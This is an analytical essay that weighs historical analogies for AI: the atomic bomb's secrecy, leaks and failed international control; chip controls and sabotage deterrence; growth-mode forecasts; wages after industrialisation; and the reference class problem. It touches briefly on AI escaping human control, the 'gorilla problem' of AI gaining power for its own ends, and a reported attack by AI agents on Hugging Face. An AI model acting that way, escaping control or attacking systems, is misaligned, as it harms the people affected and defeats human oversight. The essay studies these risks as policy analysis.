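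The bomb is also worth studying because, like AI, it had no close precedent. Physicists and politicians in the 1930s and 1940s had to decide what to do about a weapon nobody had seen, and we know how their decisions turned out.

The atomic bomb was a sudden break from earlier weapons by some measures but not others. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that plutonium is about two million times as powerful as the same weight of the best earlier explosive. But building one more plutonium bomb probably cost more than TNT with the same explosive power. Conventional bombs killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single raid in March 1945, while the Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 immediately and 140,000 within five months. Ord suggests that other transformative technologies may also improve suddenly on one measure and only gradually on another.

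### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear technology or the Cold War. They deal with four problems:

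- how people tried to control nuclear technology in its first years
- how rival states can avoid a war or a dangerous race
- what international agencies and treaties could do
- how a country can regulate safety at home, as it does with nuclear power stations

The works on domestic safety are quite optimistic. One idea is to copy modern nuclear regulation, in which an operator has to show that certain risks stay below a fixed level.

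The 43 works give similar reasons for making the comparison. Both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, could shift the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. The works also list similar differences. AI is software, it changes faster, private companies dominate it, outsiders would struggle to check what anyone is doing with it, and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

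Hatz argues that despite these differences, the comparison can be useful for purposes other than copying nuclear policy. Nuclear strategists developed concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help to describe a rivalry over AI. Nuclear history also contains failures to avoid. Serious people once proposed putting all nuclear weapons under international control, which makes it easier to discuss equally bold proposals for AI.

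This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but Hatz's selection criteria limit what it can show. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations. Her 43 works therefore probably exclude writers who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach us about AI.

Warnings also require more similarity than Hatz suggests. If a plan failed in 1946 because two governments mistrusted each other, it is a warning about AI only if governments mistrust each other now. A nuclear policy that worked can also be a warning, if whatever made it work is missing for AI. Either way, we need to know what caused the policy to succeed or fail, a link that Hesse called a vertical relation. The early history of the bomb is documented well enough for us to look for such causes.

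### Szilárd's attempts at secrecy

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd, then living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one reaction set off further reactions. He patented the idea in 1934 and later gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. The patent neither hid the technology nor brought it to the military's attention, and according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace could not tell which of the two he had intended.

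In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms, which made the idea of a chain reaction much more obvious. Szilárd wanted to ask other physicists to keep quiet about it, but a bad cold delayed him. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week of each other.

Fermi and Szilárd, both at Columbia University, disagreed about what caution required. Szilárd recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking every precaution. "Conservative" is just as ambiguous in arguments about AI, where it can describe a forecaster who expects little to change or a safety engineer who prepares for a great deal to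 go wrong.

In March 1939, experiments at Columbia and in Paris showed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Fermi wanted to publish, while Szilárd and Edward Teller did not, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history. Their group tried to persuade physicists everywhere to agree voluntarily to stop publishing. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Joliot-Curie refused, according to the official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* in March and April. On 29 April, German officials met secretly to discuss fission, and the war office began a secret project straight afterwards. Grace concludes that the French publication caused several powers to start nuclear programmes.

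Szilárd had more success later, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Ord notes that Fermi's paper might not have helped them, because Soviet physicists published accurate measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently didn't notice. Grace thinks Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project was far behind for other reasons.

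Szilárd's foresight is encouraging for people who want to prepare for AI, but the agreement he sought looks harder to repeat. It depended on a small community of physicists, and one refusal was enough to break it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that AI is more international and more public than nuclear technology was, so many more people would have to keep to a similar agreement.

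### Leaks from the Manhattan Project

Once the United States committed to building a bomb, it took secrecy much further. The Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak, hid its main research laboratory in the desert at Los Alamos. Soviet spies still obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages of information, by one Soviet estimate.

In September 1941 John Cairncross, who worked for a British minister, gave the Soviet Union a summary of the MAUD report, the British study of whether an atomic bomb was feasible. American scientists did not see the report until about the same time, because the head of the American programme had filed his copy away without showing it to them. In October 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

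Even attempts at secrecy revealed information. In 1940, Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals. In August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published Smyth's official account of the project, then removed a sentence about a problem with reactors from the second edition. The Soviets compared the two editions sentence by sentence and learned that the problem was important.

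Ord uses this history to argue against a plan to make AI more powerful first and work out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence. The plan assumes that the leading developer will have time to spare. Ord estimates that even with security as good as Los Alamos's, key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be only just behind, so safety research has to happen alongside research on making AI more powerful.

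Ord takes seriously the objection that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully. It was a wartime ally of the United States and Britain, so its spies were not helping an enemy, and communism appealed to many intellectuals and workers. Those conditions may not recur. Ord replies that other beliefs, such as a commitment to openness in technology, could lead people to leak secrets.

AI also differs from the bomb in a way that makes his argument stronger. Spying probably saved the Soviet Union only a year or two. It still had to find uranium and build reactors, and it did not test a bomb until August 1949. Someone who stole an AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, would have the finished model. They would need computers to run it, but far fewer than the developer used to train it.

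A writer for Lawfare thinks digital technology is so easy to copy that AI will spread even faster than earlier weapons did, and the leader in a race will gain very little. This is plausible if progress stays steady. But during an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could mean a very large lead in capability.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

After Hiroshima, the US government seriously considered giving up its monopoly on the bomb. In March 1946, advisers including Oppenheimer drew up the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own all the material that could fuel a bomb and to carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain too much if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

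Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, made the plan harsher before he presented it in June. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and could not use a Security Council veto to avoid it. Its first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans gave up anything comparable.

The Soviet Union proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each country would decide how to punish its own violators. In the final vote in December, ten countries supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

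Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, saw why the Soviets would object to Baruch's order of events. He wrote that they had only two cards to play, which were American ignorance of their uranium supplies and of their scientific progress. Baruch was asking them to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue the game.

Zaidi and Dafoe think a better plan would probably have failed too. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb, and Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Many American officials weren't very worried about an arms race, because they expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

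Some of these causes could easily recur with AI. If one country had much better AI than another, the two would probably disagree about which should open its data centres to inspectors first, and the leading country might again overestimate its lead. Other causes, such as Stalin's attitudes and the quarrels over postwar Europe, were specific to that period. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

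Later agreements on nuclear weapons were less ambitious. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. In 1946 there was no such balance, and the Baruch Plan would have required the weaker side to stop trying to catch up.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligent AI, concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. The IAEA was a partial measure of this kind, but it began only in 1957, eleven years after the Baruch Plan, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. If AI advances much faster than nuclear weapons did, a similar delay could do far more harm.

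### Chips as uranium

Governments that cannot agree to own a technology jointly may still be able to control the materials it needs. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which the Hiroshima bomb used, and separating it took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Separation requires rare and expensive plants, so inspectors can monitor it.

In a 2024 paper that Hatz discusses, Sastry and colleagues suggest treating advanced computer chips in a similar way. Developers need large numbers of them to train the most capable models. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. This gives governments a way to control AI that data and algorithms don't, because those are much easier to copy.

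Sastry and colleagues admit that the comparison has limits. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. And once someone releases a trained model's weights, other people can use the model without the chips that went into training it. Nuclear weapons don't spread in quite this way, because someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain uranium.

The first attempt to control uranium is a further reason for caution. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to make rapid use of its low-grade ore, but the Soviets tested a bomb four years after the war. As Ord points out, low-grade ore is so abundant that nobody could have kept uranium from other countries in the long run.

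An AI developer without the best chips might likewise buy more of the second-best, or find algorithms that need less computing power. Controlling chips therefore seems more likely to delay a rival than to stop it. A delay could still help if people used the time to make AI safer or to negotiate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", which adapts nuclear deterrence to AI. Its model is mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In the paper's version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no country tries to dominate the world with superintelligence because its rivals would sabotage the project first. Rivals might hack into a training run or, in the extreme, attack the data centres.

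Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice, as in mutual assured destruction. In this respect, MAIM is closer to the preventive strike on the Soviet bomb programme that several American generals favoured in the late 1940s.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States never launched that strike. The public was tired of war, and the country had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947. Military planners had too little intelligence to choose targets. Officials were also too confident in their lead, and the Soviet test in 1949 surprised most of them.

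MAIM has a similar weakness. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that MAIM depends on countries observing each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the same problem among the most obvious limits of the nuclear analogy. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* explains that enforcement by sabotage assumes outsiders can detect when progress reaches some level and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Satellites make large building projects harder to hide than they were in 1949, but they don't show how capable the models inside a data centre are.

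In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so capable countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway. This may well be right, but a country would also need to know when to carry out the sabotage. If it couldn't see its rival's progress, it might act too late, or attack a harmless project out of fear.

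AI may also lack the stopping point that helped stabilise the nuclear rivalry. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after a surprise attack, more weapons add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop giving a strategic advantage.

In April 2026, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller drew on the Cold War to give advice nearly opposite to MAIM's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* proposes that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient, whereas MAIM works only if each side's AI projects remain vulnerable.

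The Cold War can support both proposals because deterrence relied on cities being vulnerable and weapons being well protected. Applying this to AI requires deciding whether a data centre is more like a city or a missile silo. It could be like both, since the same computers might serve hospitals and banks one day and train a superintelligence the next.

### Many uses, private owners and no Hiroshima

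A country can give up nuclear weapons without giving up anything its citizens use in daily life. Renouncing advanced AI would mean giving up much more, because it is a general-purpose technology.

The planners of 1946 faced a smaller version of this problem, because many people hoped that atomic energy would bring cheap electricity and new medicines. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have let countries run power stations on uranium "denatured" so that nobody could turn it into a bomb, but this turned out to be technically impossible. Separating safe from dangerous AI may be harder still, because a single model can help to design both medicines and poisons.

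Governments built the bomb, but companies are building AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing it whatever governments do. This makes the Acheson–Lilienthal plan hard to copy. The US government could offer to hand over its bombs, but it would have to take AI away from the companies that own it. It could more easily regulate them, as it regulates nuclear power. But the companies would have a say in the rules. During the war, Roosevelt kept the atomic scientists out of decisions about nuclear policy, whereas OpenAI's leaders were among those who proposed an agency like the IAEA for AI.

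AI has also had no event comparable to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe think the bomb's spectacular effects and the recent experience of a terrible war helped make radical proposals acceptable. The risk of an AI accident is subtler, and to many people it sounds far-fetched. Alarming incidents have occurred, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but none has produced agreement on what the main danger is.

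Talks on international control of nuclear weapons had failed within about sixteen months of Hiroshima, so that precedent gives little reason to expect an AI disaster to produce the agreement that is missing now.

### What the physicists could calculate

Physicists could estimate a bomb's power before anyone had built one, though their first attempts varied widely. In May 1939, Francis Perrin estimated that a bare sphere of uranium-235 would need to weigh 44 tons to sustain a chain reaction. Less than a year later, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out how a bomb could use uranium-235 and put the figure at a pound or two. By July 1941, four years before Hiroshima, the MAUD report contained much better estimates of the explosion, though not of the cost. The actual figures below come from Ord or follow from his numbers.

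| | MAUD report, 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in each bomb | 10 kg | about 51 kg |
| Energy of the explosion, in tons of TNT | 3,600 | about 13,000 |
| Energy per kilogram of uranium-235 | 360 | about 250 |
| Cost of the plants | $20 million | at least $870 million |
| Operating cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million |

The physicists were roughly right about the energy in a kilogram of uranium because they had a theory of how it would explode. They had no comparable theory of what a new industry would cost, and the plants cost more than forty times their estimate.

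Theory also helped them investigate a possible catastrophe. In 1942 Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air or the sea and burn the whole world. He and his colleagues calculated that this could not happen. Nobody outside the project could check their work, because it was secret.

They were right, but such calculations can go badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, Los Alamos scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb that they expected to release as much energy as five million tons of TNT. It released three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in it would add nothing to the explosion.

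AI developers have no equivalent theory. They can predict fairly well how much better a language model will guess the next word if they train it with more computing power. But they cannot deduce from this which abilities it will have or what it will try to do, so they train the model and then test it. Teller knew what he had to calculate, but nobody knows what calculation would show whether a machine far more intelligent than people would stay under human control.

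This is also a problem for the proposal to regulate AI like nuclear power. An engineer can estimate how often a reactor's cooling pump will fail, because people understand pumps and have records of thousands of them. The law could require an AI developer to show that its next model had less than a one-in-a-million chance of escaping control, but the developer would have no comparable way to estimate that chance.

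## Are the farming and industrial revolutions, or the rise of humans, closer comparisons?

Printing spread through a farming economy, and electricity and nuclear weapons arrived in an industrial one, but none of them started a new kind of economy. Some writers expect AI that could do all the inventing to cause a change that large, so they compare it with the beginning of farming or industry, or with the rise of humans.

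Robin Hanson has worked out the comparison with farming and industry in the most detail. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he argues that even fire, writing and computers barely changed the economy's long-run growth rate, while a very few innovations raised it enormously. An innovation that improved only one sector could not raise growth that much. Machines that replaced human labour might, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Machines no cleverer than people would be enough, provided factories could make them faster than parents can raise new workers.

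### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson calls each long period of roughly steady growth a "growth mode". The last column of this table is the industrial economy's doubling time of 15 years divided by each past speed-up.

| Growth mode | Began | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if the speed-up recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 2 million years ago | about 250,000 years | – | – |
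| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | about 250 times | about 3 weeks |
| Industry | in the past few centuries | about 15 years | about 60 times | 3 months |

This is a wide range. After one year, an economy that doubled every three months would be 16 times as large, and one that doubled every three weeks would be more than 100,000 times as large.

Hanson's published figures are even more extreme. The IEEE Spectrum article gives a doubling time of "a week to a month", which does not follow from the numbers printed beside it. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The paper starts from a different doubling time, the 6.3 years of the industrial mode in Hanson's preferred model. In that model, the world economy has been doubling only every 15 years or so because it is still partway through a slow transition. Dividing 6.3 years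 by the model's past speed-ups, which range from about 144 to 246, gives the paper's range.

Another model in the same paper fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller steps, and the next doubling time could then be anything from under three weeks to four years. The precision of "one to two weeks" therefore comes largely from the choice of curve. Hanson is fairly modest about the result, claiming in the abstract of the final version only that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode with a doubling time of days. He later complained that the magazine had printed "I expect" where his draft said "may".

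He also tried to estimate when the next mode would begin. The economy doubled about nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era, and by 2008 it had doubled ten times in the industrial era, so a new mode looked overdue. But by his own test, the method is worse at estimating dates than growth rates. When he refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, the date at which industry became dominant moved from 2020 to 2060, while the estimated doubling time barely changed.

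### One long acceleration

Where Hanson saw separate eras, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single accelerating curve to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He assumed that the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, he gives the core of the model as

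growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*,

where *y* is world product and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast.

A larger economy might grow faster because any number of people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a plough. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose every input grows in each generation by the amount of output the economy was producing. After one generation there are two units of each input. Doubling the labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is 4. After the second generation there are six units of each input and output is 36, and after the third, output is 1,764.

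Roodman then added random shocks, so that events like the Black Death could affect growth long afterwards, and simulated 10,000 alternative histories. Actual world product stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman still gives 2047 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026).

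Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't expect it to. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or crash. When he changed a related model so that growth used up natural resources, the boom ended in a collapse. Growth can also accelerate forever without output ever becoming infinite, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out. This would happen, for example, if each doubling of output added one percentage point to the growth rate.

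In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues used a similar curve in a model that implied an infinite human population by 2026. They set the date at Friday, 13 November, evidently as a joke. The model has just failed, since there were a little over eight billion people on that day. The population growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fallen by half.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

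In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) thinks economic growth stopped accelerating because population growth did. For most of history, more output meant more food, which meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. From about 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, which broke this loop. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900.

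AI could close the loop again if machines could do any job more cheaply than a person, because businesses could then turn extra output into extra workers by building more machines. Davidson added this idea to standard models of economic growth and found that many of them then predict explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy would double in a little over two and a half years, far slower than in Hanson's extrapolation.

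Some of the evidence for the old loop comes from five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. The economist Michael Kremer found that ranking them by population in 10,000 BCE gives the same order as ranking them by technology in 1500. Two random rankings of five regions would match exactly one time in 120. But the regions differed in other ways, and Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

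In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that good enough AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than a third that it would then cause explosive growth. The 30% looks low now that AI does much of the work of AI research, though the AI would also have to do physical work. If such AI is almost certain this century, the same calculation gives a probability of more than a third.

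Economists have been much more doubtful. In the survey Davidson discusses, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. He notes that few of them specialised in such long forecasts and the survey didn't mention advanced AI.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that explosive forecasts depend on a "knife-edge". In a model where machines do all the work, growth accelerates without limit if doubling the machines slightly more than doubles output, but fades if it slightly less than doubles output. This is a fair warning about models in which labour drops out, but Davidson makes the same complaint about models of steady growth, most of which also need some quantity to have exactly the right value. The practical question is whether something that machines can't multiply, such as land, energy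 or regulatory approval, would limit output. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that such a bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, but he admitted he had spent very little time on the question.

### Few cases and poor data

Hanson's method relies on very few cases. In *Outside View of Singularity* he counts perhaps four transitions: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Only the last two sped up an economy that already existed. We can't infer much from two cases about the size of the next speed-up, or whether there will be one.

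The ancient figures are also partly guesswork. Nobody recorded world product in 5000 BCE, so researchers estimate the population and assume that most people lived near subsistence. Roodman quotes a widely used set of population estimates whose compilers wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Small changes in these guesses can have large effects. Hanson starts with 10,000 early humans two million years ago. The economic historian Brad DeLong, whose estimates of world product Hanson uses, now starts with 10,000 foragers only 75,000 years ago (*WEEK 2*, notes for a graduate course, 2026). If their numbers grew steadily from there to 4 million by 10,000 BCE, they doubled about every 7,000 years. Growth under farming was then only about eight times as fast as under hunting, not 250 times, and the same speed-up today would give a doubling time of nearly two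 years instead of three weeks. DeLong's starting point may be unusually low, so this isn't necessarily a better estimate of hunting-era growth, but it shows how little we know about the speed-up behind Hanson's most dramatic figure.

Poor data also make it hard to tell whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than Roodman's model predicts from earlier data, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a real break. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be in the past. He calls the data "so bad" that his mathematics may give no more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate". Garfinkel thinks that growth before industry may have been too messy to fit any neat curve.

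### What growth looks like now

World growth shows no sign of an explosion yet. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts it at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). For the United States, where much of the AI industry is based, it forecasts 2.3% in both years. AI investment is supporting growth, but the IMF says it "remains to be seen" whether this will lead to faster productivity growth, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026).

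These figures are evidence against the curves, especially Roodman's. At 3.1% a year, the world economy takes almost 23 years to double, not 15, and Hanson's extrapolation would then give a range of about five weeks to four and a half months. Without the random shocks, Roodman's formula makes output infinite in 2047 only if growth is already between 8 and 9%. Starting from 3.1% instead moves the date to about 2085.

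In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky suggests that the past two centuries, in which growth hasn't accelerated much, could be a "blip". Davidson points out that world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Each rate was far outside previous experience, so it would be a mistake to rule out 30% just because nobody has seen it. But a forecaster in the early 1970s who expected growth to keep accelerating would have been wrong for more than 50 years.

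Steady growth is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a fast-growing sector hardly affects overall economic growth while it is small. At first, a sector that made up 0.1% of the economy and doubled every year would add only 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Seven years later, it would be about a tenth of the economy and would add nearly 10 points a year. Such a change would barely show in growth statistics beforehand, so it makes more sense to watch how much work AI can do without people.

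### Who gained from the earlier revolutions?

We could forecast growth correctly and still not know how most people would live. In the farming era, the extra output mostly fed extra people. DeLong writes that those who switched from hunting and gathering to growing grain became shorter, sicker and more unequal, and that life for the overwhelming majority remained short and hard until at least 1500.

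The Industrial Revolution eventually made ordinary people much richer, but historians disagree about how soon. The economic historian Robert Allen, whose work Kishtainy (2025) describes in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. In his account, wages began to keep up with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century. Allen calls the delay "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

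Others have found earlier gains. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson concluded in 1983 that real wages had nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein later estimated much smaller gains, which supported the idea of a long pause, while Gregory Clark's estimates were larger again. Much of the disagreement is about prices, because historians have to work out from patchy records what workers paid for things like rent and clothing. If the larger estimates are right, many people who started work in 1820 were clearly better off by middle age, whereas on Allen's account someone who started in 1790 could have worked for fifty years and seen little improvement.

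An average also hides what happened in particular trades. In the 1760s the spinning jenny made yarn cheap, which increased the demand for weavers and raised their wages. Then the power loom automated weaving too, and Engels found hand-loom weavers working 18 hours a day for very little. Programmers who earn more today because AI makes them more productive could, like weavers in 1780, later see their own work automated and their pay fall.

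Kishtainy explains the eventual recovery in wages using work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Machines displaced workers from old tasks, but industry also created new tasks that people did better than machines, such as the work of engineers and telephone operators. If AI took the new tasks too, the pause in wage growth might never end. Kishtainy thinks this is still a long way off, because so much work is physical, like cutting hair or comforting a crying toddler.

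### Horses and engines

Horses did go through a change like this. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the early 1980s that machines might do to workers what tractors had done to horses. In Gregory Clark's account of Britain, the number of working horses peaked in 1901, more than a century after James Watt improved the steam engine. Until then, steam had often made horses more useful, because they carried goods to and from the railway stations. The internal combustion engine could do that work too, and within about two decades more than a third of the horses' jobs were gone. Horses could still have found work at a low enough price, but that price no longer covered their feed.

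This comparison shows why a long record of machines raising wages doesn't guarantee that they will keep doing so. But it assumes that AI will take over nearly all paid work and that people have nothing else to live on. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote. Hanson thinks wages might well fall too low to live on, but that the wealth of people who own land and businesses would grow about as fast as the economy, and that a small part of this wealth could keep everyone in comfort. That would depend on the owners or a government sharing it.

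### Humans and other apes

The comparison with apes is about control. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide to do with their forests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "the gorilla problem" for the worry that we could end up in the same position with AI.

Comparing AI to the rise of humans assumes that humans gained their power through intelligence, that AI could get far enough ahead of us in the same way, and that it would use its power for its own ends. The first assumption needs qualifying. Roodman starts his data in 10,000 BCE partly because human society took on its modern character only after language developed, 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Before that, an innovation such as a better hand axe may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants. This is not very reassuring, though, because AI already has language,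 and copies of a system can share what they learn much faster than people can.

The assumption about ends is the easiest to dispute. Gorillas didn't design humans, and they couldn't test us or keep us from having children. People train AI systems and can refuse to release them. This is a large advantage as long as testing works and the people in charge will act on the results.

The ape comparison also treats the newcomers as one group. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson argues that a small team is unlikely to leave everyone else behind. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominance. Yudkowsky replies that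 Engelbart's tools did too little to help build better tools, and he thinks even farming is too modest a comparison for AI.

### Does it matter that humans did the adapting?

Farming and industry spread partly because people could copy them. Hanson thinks this is why the pioneers of farming and industry didn't defeat all their rivals, whereas one early form of life seems to have done so. Many hunters lost their land to farmers, and many weavers lost their living to factories, but their children could learn to farm or to run a machine. Chimpanzees had no such way to join in the rise of humans, nor did horses when tractors replaced them.

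The rate of growth may not depend on whether people or machines do the adapting. Davidson's loop requires workers whose numbers increase with output, and those workers could just as well be machines.

It matters much more for wages and power. British factory owners needed workers, so a strike could stop production, and governments had reason to listen to the strikers. This probably helped workers win higher pay and eventually the vote. If AI did all the work, a strike would not stop production. People might still keep control through laws, property and the design of the machines, but they would have to arrange this deliberately, and perhaps quickly. If the economy doubled every three months, it would grow 256-fold in the two years a parliament might take to pass a law.

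## Can a probability be given to something that has never happened?

To turn these comparisons into a probability, we have to decide which past cases AI belongs with. Insurers face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose a 24-year-old in Leeds drives an old van and has never had an accident. Young drivers, drivers in Leeds, van drivers and drivers with clean records all crash at different rates, and she belongs to all four groups. An insurer could count only the drivers who share several of these traits with her, but each added trait leaves fewer drivers to count, and with enough traits she is the only one left.

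The probability given to an event can depend on which class of events it is grouped with, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Hájek argues that all the main accounts of probability have a version of this problem, including the one that treats a probability as a person's degree of belief rather than a frequency. So a forecaster who calls a number a personal estimate still has to decide what to base it on.

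According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the choice of data might change an estimate for car accidents by about 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. Insurers also make many predictions at once, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can then keep this problem small, even though they cannot solve it for an individual case. A company with a million customers can check which ways of grouping them best predicted last year's claims. Nobody can do that for transformative AI, because there are no past cases to check against.

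### Experiments on the outside view

The outside view, which bases a forecast on the record of similar cases, owes much of its reputation to experiments on students. Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* summarises several by the psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues. In one, people who were asked to describe where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group was asked only when they would finish, and their average answer was four days before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before.

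In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline. Students were also badly overconfident, with only 45% finishing a project by the date they had been 99% sure they would meet.

In a classroom survey by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), students said they had finished 68% of their previous projects later than they expected. They had the information they needed to make better forecasts but didn't use it, and people like them still thought their latest forecasts were realistic.

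In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) explains why past deadlines are such a good guide to new ones. There are many past cases, they resemble the new case as closely as they resemble each other, and roughly the same causes are at work each time. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. It also helps that anyone could have chosen the right class of past cases before seeing the results, and that students' plans tend to be wrong in a known direction.

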